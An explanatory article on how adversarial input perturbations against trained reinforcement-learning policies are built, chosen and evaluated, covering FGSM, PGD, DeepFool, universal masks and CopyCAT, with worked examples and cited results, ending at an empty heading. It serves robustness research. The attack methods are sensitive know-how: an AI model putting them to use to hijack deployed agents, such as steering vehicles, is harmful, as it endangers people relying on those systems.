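# How adversarial attacks on reinforcement-learning policies are constructed and selected

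## What does it mean to attack a trained policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make decisions that earn reward. The agent acts on an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a road. Training produces a policy, which is a function (usually a neural network) that maps what the agent observes to an action. An adversarial attack on a trained policy changes the network's input without changing its weights. The attacker adds a small computed pattern, called a perturbation, to what the agent observes, which makes the policy take an action it otherwise would not.

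Researchers first found this weakness in image classifiers. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) was among the first papers to show that policies trained on raw pixels share it. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021), a trained agent beat the computer at Pong by 21 points in every test game, but lost every game by 21 points when the attack changed each pixel by at most 1% of the brightness range. Random noise within the same limit did no significant harm, so the pattern of the changes matters far more than their size.

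### The agent and its game

Most of the experiments use Atari 2600 games, in a set-up that goes back to *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013). The agent gets the screen image, the changes in score, a signal when the game ends and the list of legal actions, but has no access to the emulator's internal memory. Mnih and colleagues convert each 210 by 160 pixel colour frame to grey, then shrink and crop it to 84 by 84.

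A single frame cannot show which way a ball is moving, so the network takes the last four processed frames as input (*Learning to Play*, 2026). That input is 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers. The network outputs one number for each legal action, and the games Mnih and colleagues tried had between 4 and 18 actions.

An episode is one complete play of the game. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) sets out conventions that many later experiments share. The agent chooses an action every fourth frame and repeats it in between, so a stack of four observed frames covers 16 frames of play. The episode ends when the game does, or after 27,000 decisions, which is 30 minutes of real time. The emulator also uses "sticky actions", which means that with probability 0.25 it repeats the previous action instead of taking the new one. The same policy can therefore play two quite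 different episodes from the same start, so a single episode is weak evidence of how well an attack works.

The return is the total reward that the agent collects. During training it usually includes a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a point scored 100 decisions from now counts for about 0.37 of a point scored now. Researchers normally report an attack's damage in terms of the undiscounted game score. In Pong, this is the agent's points minus its opponent's, which ranges from −21 to +21.

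The Q-value, or action value, Q(s, a) is the return to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent that works by Q-values takes the action with the largest one, and this is what makes it easy to mislead. The attacker has no need to make the estimates absurd. If "left" stands at 4.1 and "right" at 4.0, any perturbation that closes a gap of 0.1 changes the action. (If the estimates are accurate, such near-ties are also the moments at which the choice matters least, so a changed action is not yet a damaged agent.)

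Four training algorithms come up repeatedly:

- DQN, the deep Q-network of Mnih and colleagues, trains a network to estimate Q-values and takes the action with the largest.
- Rainbow, in the description of Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is DQN with several complementary improvements combined.
- A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates how good the current situation is, and uses the critic's estimates to correct the actor.
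- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) also updates the policy directly, but keeps each new version close to the old one.

The algorithms produce policies that are similar in ways that matter to an attacker. In a game with a fixed list of actions, each algorithm trains a network with one output per action, and anyone who has the weights can compute how each pixel affects each output.

### Observation and state

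The observation is what the environment sends at one moment, here the newest frame. The state is the network's full input, here the stack of four frames. *CopyCAT* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2020), which presents an attack that steers a policy with patterns computed in advance, bases its setting on this difference. It defines the state as sₜ = f(oₜ, o₁:ₜ₋₁), meaning that the agent builds its state from the newest observation and stored earlier ones. For Atari, f stacks the last four observations.

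When the newest frame arrives, the other three frames in the state are already in the agent's memory, so an attacker who wants to perturb the whole state has to write into that memory. An attacker who perturbs only the newest observation can work between the environment and the agent, for instance by tampering with a camera feed. Many earlier attacks on policies assumed write access to the memory. Tekgul and Marchal object that an attacker with that much control doesn't need subtle perturbations, because it could overwrite the memory and ruin the agent's play directly. This objection is hard to answer for real deployments, though whole-state attacks still make sense as a worst-case test.

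The agent stores a perturbed frame like any other, so the frame stays in the four-frame stack for three more decisions. The state contains three clean frames and one perturbed frame only at the first attacked step. From the fourth attacked step onwards, all four frames are perturbed, and the attacker may have chosen each perturbation to force a different action.

Surveys of the field use "state" and "observation" differently from CopyCAT. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) and *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) use "state" for the true condition of the environment, such as the positions of the cars and the colour of the traffic lights, and "observation" for what the agent perceives of it. By these definitions, all four frames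 in the stack are observations. CopyCAT's usage is more convenient for describing attacks on inputs because it distinguishes what an outside attacker can reach from what lies within the agent.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list five points of attack: the environment, observations (the policy's inputs), rewards, actions and policies. Some attackers tamper with training, which Demontis and colleagues call poisoning, while CopyCAT and related attacks target a trained policy whose weights no longer change. An opponent in a shared environment can also mislead a policy by its behaviour alone. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Adversarial Policies* with a simulated humanoid that never stood up but still stopped a runner in 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for a normal opponent.

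### How large is a small change?

An attacker with no limit could replace the frame with a picture of a different situation, and the agent might then, unsurprisingly, act differently. Researchers therefore limit the size of the change with a norm bound, ε. Unless they name another norm, ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any single input value (the L∞ norm). Tekgul and Marchal scale pixel values from 0 to 1, so their ε of 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 steps between black and white.

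The other common measure is Euclidean length, the L2 norm: square the change in every pixel, add up the squares and take the root. An 84 by 84 frame has 7,056 pixels. If every one of them changes by 0.03, the length is

√(7,056 × 0.03²) = 84 × 0.03 = 2.52.

Under a per-pixel bound of ε = 0.03, a perturbation of a single 84×84 frame can have a Euclidean length of at most 2.52. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a standard one-step attack, reaches this maximum because it normally moves every pixel up or down by the full ε. Hussenot and colleagues give an example of a perturbation under the same bound that makes a Space Invaders agent do nothing, and its length is only 0.78. This corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) change of about 0.009 per pixel, less than a third of what the bound allows. Two attacks with the same ε can therefore differ threefold in length, and a comparison that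 reports only ε leaves out this difference.

It also matters how much of the input the attacker perturbs. A change of 0.03 to every pixel in all four frames of the state has length 168 × 0.03 = 5.04, twice the length for one frame. The perturbed image must also remain valid, so Hussenot and colleagues clip each attacked observation to the range from 0 to 255, which removes any negative change to a pixel that is already black. On a dark game screen, the perturbation that reaches the policy may therefore be much weaker than the one the attacker computed.

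### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the policy's weights and can calculate which changes to the input push the output in the direction they want. Read access to the weights is enough, and the basic form of CopyCAT assumes nothing more. Demontis and colleagues call the white-box setting often unrealistic but useful, because it lets a system's designer estimate the worst case.

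An attack is black-box when the attacker cannot read the policy's weights. The attacker's options then depend largely on whether it can query the policy, that is, submit inputs and record the resulting actions. Queries let the attacker search by trial and error, but according to Schott and colleagues this usually takes hundreds to thousands of queries. That makes the approach poorly suited to a game that runs at 60 frames a second if the attacker needs a new perturbation for every decision. An attacker that can neither read the weights nor query the policy has to use a surrogate, a policy it can inspect, and hope for transfer, meaning that what fools the surrogate also fools the target. Some attacks combine these methods, such as the black-box version of CopyCAT, which uses both surrogates and queries.

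Papers use these labels inconsistently. Demontis and colleagues reserve "black-box" for an attacker who knows nothing about the system and call surrogate attacks "grey-box". Two papers that both report black-box success may therefore have given their attackers quite different knowledge of the system.

Attackers also differ in their aims. The weakest aim is to cause any wrong action. An untargeted attack of this kind pushes the policy away from its preferred action without specifying another. This would count as a success by definition in image classification, where a picture of a cat has one right label, but it may achieve very little in a game. *FLARE* (Tekgul and Asokan, 2023), which presents a method for recognising stolen copies of a policy using perturbations, points out that a state has no single predefined correct action and that good policies often disagree about what to do in it.

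A targeted attack forces one chosen action. Hussenot and colleagues aim to force a whole chosen behaviour, using a target policy that supplies the action the attacker wants at every step. The attacker can write this policy by hand or train it. This aim includes the others as special cases, because the target policy can be one that plays as badly as possible. The policy can also serve some other goal of the attacker's, and their example is steering an autonomous vehicle to a place the attacker chooses. Forcing a whole behaviour is much more demanding, since the attack has to work at nearly every step and for every action the target policy may select.

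### Building, choosing and testing

Attacking a trained policy has three stages: construction, selection, and validation. The attacker first computes several candidate perturbations for the same purpose, then uses a score to choose among them, and finally applies the chosen perturbation while the policy is acting and measures the effect. In the black-box version of CopyCAT, the attacker constructs 100 candidate masks (fixed perturbations that can be added to any observation) for each action, runs a short comparison to find the best one, and then tests the selected masks in 80 new episodes.

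Validating an attack requires held-out episodes, which the attacker used neither to build the perturbation nor to select it. If the attacker selects the perturbation with the best of 100 noisy scores, that score is partly due to luck, and reporting it as the final result will tend to overstate how well the attack works.

Three of the usual measures are based on which actions the agent chooses. The fooling rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the agent's action changes. The attack success rate is the share of attacked steps at which the agent takes the target action. Action agreement is how often two policies choose the same action. Tekgul and Asokan measure it by adding the same mask to every state of an episode and giving the result to both policies. A made-up example with five steps shows how far the three measures can diverge.

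| Step | Action without attack | Target action | Action under attack | Second policy, same perturbed input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | left | fire | fire | left |
| 2 | fire | fire | fire | fire |
| 3 | right | left | left | right |
| 4 | left | right | fire | left |
| 5 | right | right | right | left |

The action changes at steps 1, 3 and 4, which gives a fooling rate of 60%. The agent takes the target action at every step except step 4, so the attack success rate is 80%. The two policies agree only at step 2, so their action agreement is 20%.

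The 80% success rate overstates the attack's effect. The agent would have taken the target action at steps 2 and 5 anyway, so doing nothing would have scored 40%. Hussenot and colleagues note that without an attack, the success rate is just the rate at which the two policies happen to agree, and this is the baseline to subtract. Action agreement can mislead in a similar way. Two policies that play alike and both ignore the perturbation will agree almost perfectly, so the agreement figure means little without the fooling rate.

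The remaining measure is return, which can lead to a different conclusion from the other three. Over 1,000 attacked decisions, a success rate of 99% leaves about 10 actions that the attacker did not choose, and a rate of 85% leaves about 150. If the misses were independent, the chance of forcing 20 actions in a row would be about 82% in the first case and 4% in the second. Although both success rates sound high, a manoeuvre that needs 20 correct moves in a row would usually succeed under the first attack and rarely under the second.

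Hussenot and colleagues use return to test whether their attack has taken over an agent's behaviour. They attack a DQN agent with a Rainbow agent as the target policy, in games where Rainbow scores clearly higher, and check whether the DQN agent's score rises to Rainbow's level. If it falls short, the takeover is incomplete. A matching score is weaker evidence because different ways of playing can earn the same score, so it is convincing mainly when the attack success rate is also high.

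## How is a perturbation computed that forces one chosen action?

An attacker who has the policy's weights can treat forcing a chosen action as an optimisation problem. Given a state s, a target action a′ and a bound ε, the attacker looks for a perturbation η, with no entry larger than ε in magnitude, that makes the policy take a′ when it receives s + η.

### A policy with two inputs

The method is easiest to follow on a policy small enough to attack by hand. Suppose the policy observes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and chooses between two actions with the Q-values

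Q₁ = 2x₁ and Q₂ = x₂.

At the observation (0.5, 0.8), actions 1 and 2 have Q-values of 1.0 and 0.8, so the agent chooses action 1. To force action 2, the attacker has to raise the difference Q₂ − Q₁ = x₂ − 2x₁ from −0.2 to above zero. The gradient of this difference, which gives its rate of change with each input, is (−2, +1). Lowering x₁ therefore increases the difference twice as fast as raising x₂ does.

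Because ε limits each input separately, the attacker changes both by the full ε. With ε = 0.1, the step is (−0.1, +0.1). The policy then receives (0.4, 0.9), computes Q-values of 0.8 and 0.9, and takes action 2. Action 2's Q-value minus action 1's grows by 2 + 1 = 3 per unit of ε, so any ε above 0.2/3, or about 0.067, is enough to force action 2.

The best perturbation depends on the norm. If the attacker wants the smallest Euclidean length, the best direction is the gradient itself, and (−0.08, +0.04) makes the two Q-values equal. If the limit is on the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm), the attacker changes only the most sensitive input, and lowering x₁ by 0.1 makes the Q-values equal.

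The same arithmetic explains why changes too small to see can alter the action chosen by a policy that plays from images. Suppose each of the 7,056 pixels in a frame affects the difference with the same strength m, some positively and some negatively. A perturbation with the right sign at every pixel shifts the difference by 7,056·ε·m. With random signs, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is only √7,056 = 84 times ε·m. Random noise would have to be about 84 times as large to produce the same shift. Real sensitivities are uneven, but this is the main reason random noise did so little harm in the Pong tests.

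### The loss, and why it needs a softmax

A deep network is not linear, so its gradient changes from one input to the next, and the attacker computes it afresh at the current state. The attacker also needs a single number to take the gradient of, called the loss. The usual choice for a target action is the cross-entropy

L(s) = −log π(a′|s),

where π(a′|s) is the probability that the policy gives to a′ in state s. The loss falls as the target action becomes more probable. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients for training, also gives the gradient of L with respect to the input, and the attacker steps against it. An untargeted attack puts the agent's own preferred action into the same formula and steps the other way.

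A DQN agent has no action probabilities, because it simply takes the action with the largest Q-value (the argmax). A tiny change to the input almost never changes which action that is. The output stays constant, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, solved this by passing the Q-values through a softmax,

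π(a|s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b),

which turns them into probabilities that vary smoothly with the input. They used the softmax only to compute the perturbation, and the agent under attack still took the action with the largest Q-value.

In the two-input example the softmax gives probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45, and the gradient of the loss for action 2 is about (1.10, −0.55). Stepping against its sign lowers x₁ and raises x₂, as before. With more actions, the gradient is

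∇L = Σ_a π(a|s)·(∇Q(s, a) − ∇Q(s, a′)),

so a step against it raises the target action relative to its rivals, and the most probable rivals count most.

An attacker who cannot write to an Atari agent's memory takes this gradient only with respect to the newest frame and treats the three stored frames as fixed. *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations*, a workshop study by Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, who also developed CopyCAT, gives another reason for this restriction. An attack on the whole state can perturb the same stored frame several times, which may break the norm bound. If each attack adds to what is already in memory, a frame could change by up to 4ε before it leaves the stack.

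### One step, many steps or the shortest step

FGSM takes one step of full size:

η = −ε · sign(∇L(s)).

FGSM needs a single backward pass through the network. Tekgul and Marchal measured about 1.3 milliseconds per state for an untargeted version against a DQN agent in Pong, where the attacker had about 16 milliseconds between frames. FGSM's weakness is that it relies on the gradient at the starting point for the whole step.

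This matters much more when the attacker wants one particular action. Take a policy with a single input x and the Q-values

Q_A = 0, Q_B = 10x − 3 and Q_C = 30x − 13.

Action A wins below x = 0.3, B wins between 0.3 and 0.5, and C wins above 0.5. The agent is at x = 0 and the attacker wants B. The gradient correctly indicates that x should rise, but with ε = 0.8 the step goes to x = 0.8, where C wins. The attack has stopped the preferred action and missed the target. Steps of 0.1 would have reached x = 0.4, where B wins, and the attacker could have stopped there. (A smaller ε would also have saved the one-step attack, so a larger allowance can make FGSM worse at forcing an action.)

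Iterative attacks take these smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. The standard form, which Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, sets out for the untargeted case, becomes for a target action

sₖ₊₁ = clip(sₖ − α · sign(∇L(sₖ))),

where α is the step size. The clip moves any input value that has strayed more than ε from its original back to the edge of the allowed range. This is the projection in the method's other name, projected gradient descent (PGD). For a bound on Euclidean length, the projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation until it fits. Many versions start from a slightly randomised copy of the state. Momentum versions add a decaying sum of earlier gradients to the current one, which steadies the direction when the gradient swings from step to step.

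Minimum-distance methods turn the problem round. Instead of fixing the size and seeking the largest effect, the attacker fixes the effect and seeks the smallest perturbation that achieves it. DeepFool, which Tekgul and Marchal use inside their attacks, treats the boundary between two actions as flat and computes the shortest step to it:

η = |Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)| / ‖w‖² · w, with w = ∇Q(s, b) − ∇Q(s, a),

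where a is the current action and b its rival. In the two-input example w = (−2, +1), ‖w‖² = 5 and the difference is 0.2, which gives (−0.08, +0.04), the same shortest perturbation as before. On a real network the boundary is curved, so DeepFool repeats the step until the action changes. It heads for the nearest boundary, whichever action lies beyond it, so an attacker with a target has to require that a′ beats every other action.

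The Carlini–Wagner attack solves a similar problem by numerical optimisation. It is slower but can find perturbations that simpler attacks miss. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, trained Atari agents to keep the same action when every pixel may change by up to 1/255. In Pong, one of these agents lost no points under ten steps of PGD at that size. Korkmaz ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on agents trained by this method in three other games and found changes of under 1/255 per pixel that altered the agent's best action. That result concerns single decisions, so it does not show that the agents would have lost their games.

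### What these attacks did to Atari agents

Huang and colleagues ran an early systematic test of one-step attacks. They trained agents on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders with DQN, A3C and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation). A3C, a relative of A2C, and TRPO both train the policy directly, and TRPO limits how far each update can move it. They trained five policies for each game and algorithm, kept up to three of the best, and averaged the return over ten episodes. The attack was untargeted and perturbed all four frames of the state.

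In many cases, an ε of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 cut the return by half or more. That is about a quarter of a grey level in an 8-bit image, so rounding the perturbed frames to 8 bits would remove the perturbation. The result shows how sensitive the networks are, but an attacker who can only supply 8-bit frames at the agent's resolution could not use a perturbation this small.

DQN agents were more vulnerable than the others, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For the same ε, the L1 attack did the most damage. It can change the inputs by a total of ε times the number of inputs, so with 28,224 inputs, an ε of 0.001 is enough to turn about 28 pixels from black to white. In one Pong frame, the best L1 perturbation added a fake ball below the real one. The perturbations also partly worked on policies other than the one used to compute them.

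The attacks described so far aim to stop the agent from taking its preferred action. The workshop study compared this aim with forcing an action the attacker chose. It used DQN and Rainbow agents in Space Invaders, with five trained agents per algorithm and five episodes for each. The attacker perturbed only the newest frame and computed a new perturbation at every step. Here ε is on the 0 to 255 scale, and for the L2 attacks it limits the typical change per pixel, not the largest.

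Untargeted attacks with an ε of no more than 0.2 reduced the agents to the level of random play. The one-step method was enough, although the momentum version did better. For the targeted test, Hussenot and colleagues made the DQN agent follow the choices of the higher-scoring Rainbow agent. The DQN agent's return came close to Rainbow's at an ε of about 1.5, at least seven times what the untargeted attack needed. The one-step method could stop the agent from taking its preferred action but could not reliably make it take a given one. The best returns came when more than 95% of the agent's actions matched the target.

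The CopyCAT paper by Hussenot and colleagues confirms that one gradient step is too imprecise. Its baseline was targeted FGSM on the newest frame. The baseline's attack success rate peaked at around 75% in Space Invaders, and the agent's return did not reach that of the target policy in any of the three games tested. CopyCAT's precomputed masks forced more than 99% of actions. However, CopyCAT optimises each mask over many steps and the baseline took only one, so the comparison doesn't show that fixed masks are better than fresh perturbations. In the workshop study, fresh perturbations from multi-step methods also did well.

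The two papers differ on whether untrained agents are easier to steer than trained ones. In the workshop study, a DQN agent with random weights seemed harder to steer. Bringing it to the score of a fully trained DQN took an ε of 2.7, with over 90% of actions forced. In the CopyCAT paper, one-step FGSM steered untrained agents at least as well as CopyCAT did. Hussenot and colleagues conclude from this that untrained networks are easier to fool. A random network may be closer to linear, which would favour a one-step attack, but neither paper tests this.

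### When the action is a set of numbers

A walking robot's policy outputs a real number for each joint instead of choosing from a list of actions. These numbers are usually the mean μ(s) of a Gaussian distribution from which the agent draws its action. No argmax is involved, so the natural targeted loss is ‖μ(s + η) − a′‖², the squared distance between the policy's output under the perturbation η and the action a′ that the attacker wants. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar loss in an FGSM variant, but with random targets close to the agent's original action, so the attack aims to disturb the agent rather than control it.

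Forcing an exact action vector is difficult. To a first approximation, a perturbation can move each output by at most ε times the sum of that output's sensitivities to all the inputs. That sum has few terms for a simulated four-legged robot, which may have 34 inputs where an Atari agent has 28,224, and one perturbation has to set all twelve of the robot's joints at once. Researchers may therefore choose an easier target. *SEBA* (2025), which presents a black-box attack on agents that act from images, counts a targeted attack as successful if one chosen component of the action falls in a chosen interval. By that measure, SEBA beat both PGD and an attack based on the critic in every task. The other components can take any value, though, and the chosen component may often fall in a wide interval without any attack.

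Many attacks on continuous control try to lower the value of the action rather than force a particular one. The critic can guide such an attack, but in PPO it estimates only V(s), the value of being in state s. Choosing the perturbation η that minimises V(s + η) produces an observation to which the critic assigns a low value, but the actor chooses the action and may choose the same one as before. Tekgul and Marchal encountered this problem with two simulated robots, Walker2d and Humanoid, where attacks through V needed an ε of 0.2 or more to be effective.

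Zhang and colleagues state the error precisely. The robot is still in s, so what counts is the value of taking the action π(s + η) in s, and V(s + η) measures something else. If the attacker has a critic that estimates Q(s, a), the right quantity to minimise is Q(s, π(s + η)), with the critic's own state input fixed at the true state. This still depends on the critic being accurate. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose two attacks that do without the agent's critic. One trains a new critic for the frozen policy, with a penalty that keeps its estimates from jumping when the action changes slightly. The other ignores value and maximises the difference between the action distributions with and without the perturbation. They tested these attacks on ordinary PPO agents, with these average returns over 50 episodes:

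| Robot (ε) | No attack | Random noise | Lower V(s + η) | Largest action difference | Newly trained critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid (0.075) | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

The attack through V reduced Walker2d's return by less than 1% and did not lower Humanoid's at all. Seeking the largest change in the action does not guarantee much harm either. On Walker2d, that attack reduced the return by about 3%, while the attack through the newly trained critic reduced it by 80%.

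In *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a flaw in how attackers apply PGD to stochastic policies. The usual version draws one action from the policy at the original state and another at the perturbed state, then pushes the two apart. At the start, the two distributions are nearly the same, so chance determines which action is larger and therefore the direction of the step. As a result, successive steps can cancel each other. They also argue that an agent pushed away from one action can often take a neighbouring one that works just as well.

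Their attack, DAPGD, compares the whole distributions. It maximises the Bhattacharyya distance

−ln ∫ √(π(a|s + η) · π(a|s)) da,

which is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as their overlap shrinks. The gradient is also zero when they coincide, so the attack starts from a copy of the state with a little noise added.

Duan and colleagues tested DAPGD on three tasks with a simulated racing car, using ε = 0.1 and 1,000 episodes per measurement. In the Circle task, the average reward was 42.1 without an attack, 40.9 under 100 steps of ordinary PGD and 33.5 under 100 steps of DAPGD. In the Goal task, it was 26.0 without an attack, 24.6 under 50 steps of PGD and 23.1 under a single step of FGSM. PGD's smaller effect would be expected if its steps partly cancel each other.

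Most of the gain seems to come from comparing distributions, and much less from which distance is used. A PGD variant that uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead lowered the Circle reward to 33.8. For Gaussian policies whose spread doesn't depend on the state, the two measures differ only by a constant factor, so their gradients have the same sign at every input.

DAPGD is untargeted, but its loss could also serve a targeted attack. The attacker would replace the original distribution with the desired one and minimise the distance to it.

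Attackers can also vary how much they change each input. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) presents STAR, which multiplies the FGSM step for each input by a learned weight that depends on the state. STAR moves the inputs it treats as critical by β·ε and the others by (1 − β)·ε, so with β = 0.75 the critical inputs move three times as far. A second network uses reinforcement learning to learn which inputs are critical, and its reward is the negative of the robot's reward.

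On a simulated four-legged robot called Aliengo, with ε = 0.025 and 20 episodes per attack, the average reward per step fell by 13% under FGSM, 16% under a momentum attack, 26% under 20 steps of PGD and 34% under STAR. The momentum attack was weaker than PGD here, although momentum had helped against the Space Invaders agents. STAR always changes an input by less than the full ε that FGSM uses, so its advantage can't come from larger changes. Unlike the other attacks, STAR was trained on its effect on the robot's reward over the whole episode.

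## How can one mask work on every observation?

An attacker who needs a new perturbation for each observation must compute it while the agent is playing. Several attacks avoid this by computing one mask in advance and adding it to every observation.

The two-input policy with Q₁ = 2x₁ and Q₂ = x₂ shows when this can work. The mask (−0.1, +0.1) raises Q₂ − Q₁ by 0.3 at every observation, because a linear policy has the same gradient everywhere. The gap that the mask has to close is different each time:

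| Observation | Q₂ − Q₁ without the mask | Q₂ − Q₁ with the mask | Action with the mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.5, 0.8) | −0.2 | +0.1 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.75) | −0.25 | +0.05 | 2 |
| (0.9, 0.3) | −1.5 | −1.2 | 1 |

A mask therefore has a success rate, which depends on the observations the agent receives. If x₁ and x₂ were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent would take action 2 on 25% of observations without the mask and on 40% with it (ignoring the clipping of values that leave the range). If every observation were as close to the boundary between the actions as the first two in the table, the mask would work on all of them.

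On this policy, no other perturbation with ε = 0.1 would do better at any observation. But a deep network's gradient changes from one observation to the next, so a change that strengthens the attack on one frame can weaken it on another, and the mask has to be a compromise across observations.

### Averaging the gradients

The cheapest compromise is an average. The attacker records an episode without interfering, computes the gradient of the untargeted loss at each observation, and takes one step along the mean:

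δ = ε · sign(Σᵢ ∇L(oᵢ)).

In their workshop study, Hussenot and colleagues computed such a mask from one episode of Space Invaders and added it to every frame of five episodes. The version above, which bounds the change to each pixel, had little effect. A version that follows the mean gradient itself and bounds the mask's Euclidean length reduced a Rainbow agent to random play at an ε of about 1 and a DQN agent at about 2, on the 0 to 255 scale. Perturbations computed anew for each frame did the same at 0.2, so the fixed mask had to be five to ten times as large.

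In this study, the two versions have the same Euclidean length for a given ε, so how they distribute that length across pixels may explain why one worked and the other did not. The sign version changes every pixel by the same amount. If the gradients at a pixel are +5, −4 and −0.9 on three observations, they almost cancel, but the sign version still changes that pixel by the full ε. The other version barely changes it and puts most of its length into pixels where the gradients are large and have the same sign.

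Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, average the gradients over the first k frames of an episode and add the resulting mask to all later frames. Tekgul and Marchal call this attack OSFW. The right k depends on the game. Ten frames were enough for a strong attack in Pong, but in the driving game Enduro a mask from 160 frames worked better than one from 10 or 60. In these tests, Xiao and colleagues estimated the gradients from queries, using only a fifth of the k frames. A constant mask of random noise had little effect in TORCS, a more realistic driving simulator.

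OSFW has to compute its mask during play. Tekgul and Marchal found that this took 5 to 7 seconds in Pong, so the attacker must either freeze the game or let about 100 states go by. The result also depends on how the episode begins. OSFW's effect fluctuated heavily against an A2C agent in Breakout and varied widely between episodes against a PPO agent in Freeway. Tekgul and Marchal therefore made OSFW(U), a version that averages the gradients over states from one recorded episode and uses the same mask in every later episode.

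An attacker with more time can repeat the averaged step. *CIVA* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that rely on a learned model of their visual surroundings, describes this method as UAP-RL. The attacker starts with an empty mask and goes through the recorded observations in small batches. For each batch, the attacker averages the gradients at the current mask, moves each pixel a small step in the direction of the average's sign, and clips the mask to the bound. The suggested loss is a KL divergence, which measures how much the mask changes the policy's action probabilities. As with DAPGD, the search needs a little random noise to start, because the gradient of this divergence is zero at an empty mask.

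### One mask for each action

CopyCAT also takes many averaged steps, but each of its masks has to force a particular action, so the attacker needs one mask per action and chooses one at every step of the game.

To build the masks, Hussenot and colleagues recorded 10,000 observations of the agent playing normally. For each action a, they then looked for the mask δₐ that maximises

E[log π(a | f(oₜ + δₐ, o₁:ₜ₋₁)) − α‖δₐ‖₂], subject to ‖δₐ‖∞ < ε.

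Here E is the average over the recorded observations, and f builds the state from the newest observation and the stored ones. The first term is the log-probability of the action the attacker wants when the mask is applied to the newest observation. The second term penalizes the mask's Euclidean length, with a weight α that the attacker chooses.

The formula in the CopyCAT paper has a plus sign in front of the penalty. This must be a mistake, because adding the length to a quantity that the attacker maximises would reward long masks. The sign probably comes from an earlier version of the work, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations*, where it is correct because the attacker minimises a divergence plus a penalty. The reported results also fit a subtracted penalty, since the masks succeed more often as α gets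 smaller.

The search takes eight observations at a time and computes the average gradient of the objective with respect to the mask. It then updates the mask with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel, and moves any pixel outside the allowed range back to ±ε. The gradient can be computed only if f is differentiable, as frame stacking is.

The logarithm affects which observations shape the mask. With two actions, the gradient of log π(a) at an observation is the gradient of the Q-value difference times 1 − π(a), so the observations where the mask is failing count most. In the two-input example, with the mask (−0.1, +0.1), this weight is 0.48 for (0.5, 0.8) and 0.77 for (0.9, 0.3). Schott and colleagues describe CopyCAT as maximising the average probability of the action, without the logarithm. That would make the weight π(a)(1 − π(a)), which is 0.25 for the first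 observation and 0.18 for the second. The logarithm suits an attack that has to work at nearly every step, but it also gives high weight to observations where no mask within the bound can make the policy choose action a.

During the attack, the target policy selects an action based on the current state of the game, and the attacker adds the mask for that action to the newest frame before the agent under attack receives it. This requires only one run of the target policy and one addition, with no gradient computation.

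The conditions during an attack differ from those in training in two ways. In training, the three stored frames are clean. In an attack they carry masks too, often for other actions. The agent's behaviour also changes, so it may reach parts of the game that the recordings don't cover. The 2019 version dealt with both problems directly, and the final version dropped both measures:

| | 2019 version | CopyCAT |
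| --- | --- | --- |
| Recordings | 25 episodes of the agent and 25 of the target policy | 10,000 observations of the agent |
| Stored frames in training | random noise of up to 50 grey levels added | clean |
| Limit on any one pixel | none | ε |
| Penalty | on the squared length | on the length |
| Observations per step | 128 | 8 |
| Actions forced | more than 95% | more than 99% |

An example mask from the 2019 version is close to zero over most of the frame but makes strong changes in a few places, altering one pixel by as much as 75 of the 255 grey levels. Its length is 352.6, or 1.38 when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. The final version's masks make much smaller changes to any one pixel. Its Space Invaders example has a length of 0.78 and used α = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵.

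Hussenot and colleagues tested CopyCAT on DQN agents in Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid, with a Rainbow agent as the target policy. They used five trained agents per game and 80 episodes for each. HERO is probably the hardest test for a fixed mask, because the scene changes as the player moves through it, while the background in Space Invaders stays almost the same. In all three games, the masks brought the agent's return up to Rainbow's, but only with an ε of at least 0.04 and an α below 10⁻⁶. Weaker masks could still force most actions, but they didn't reproduce Rainbow's score.

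CopyCAT outperforms one-step FGSM because the attacker searches at length for a mask before the game starts. An attacker who could search without limit at every observation would do at least as well, because they could always choose the same mask.

### Correcting the mask one state at a time

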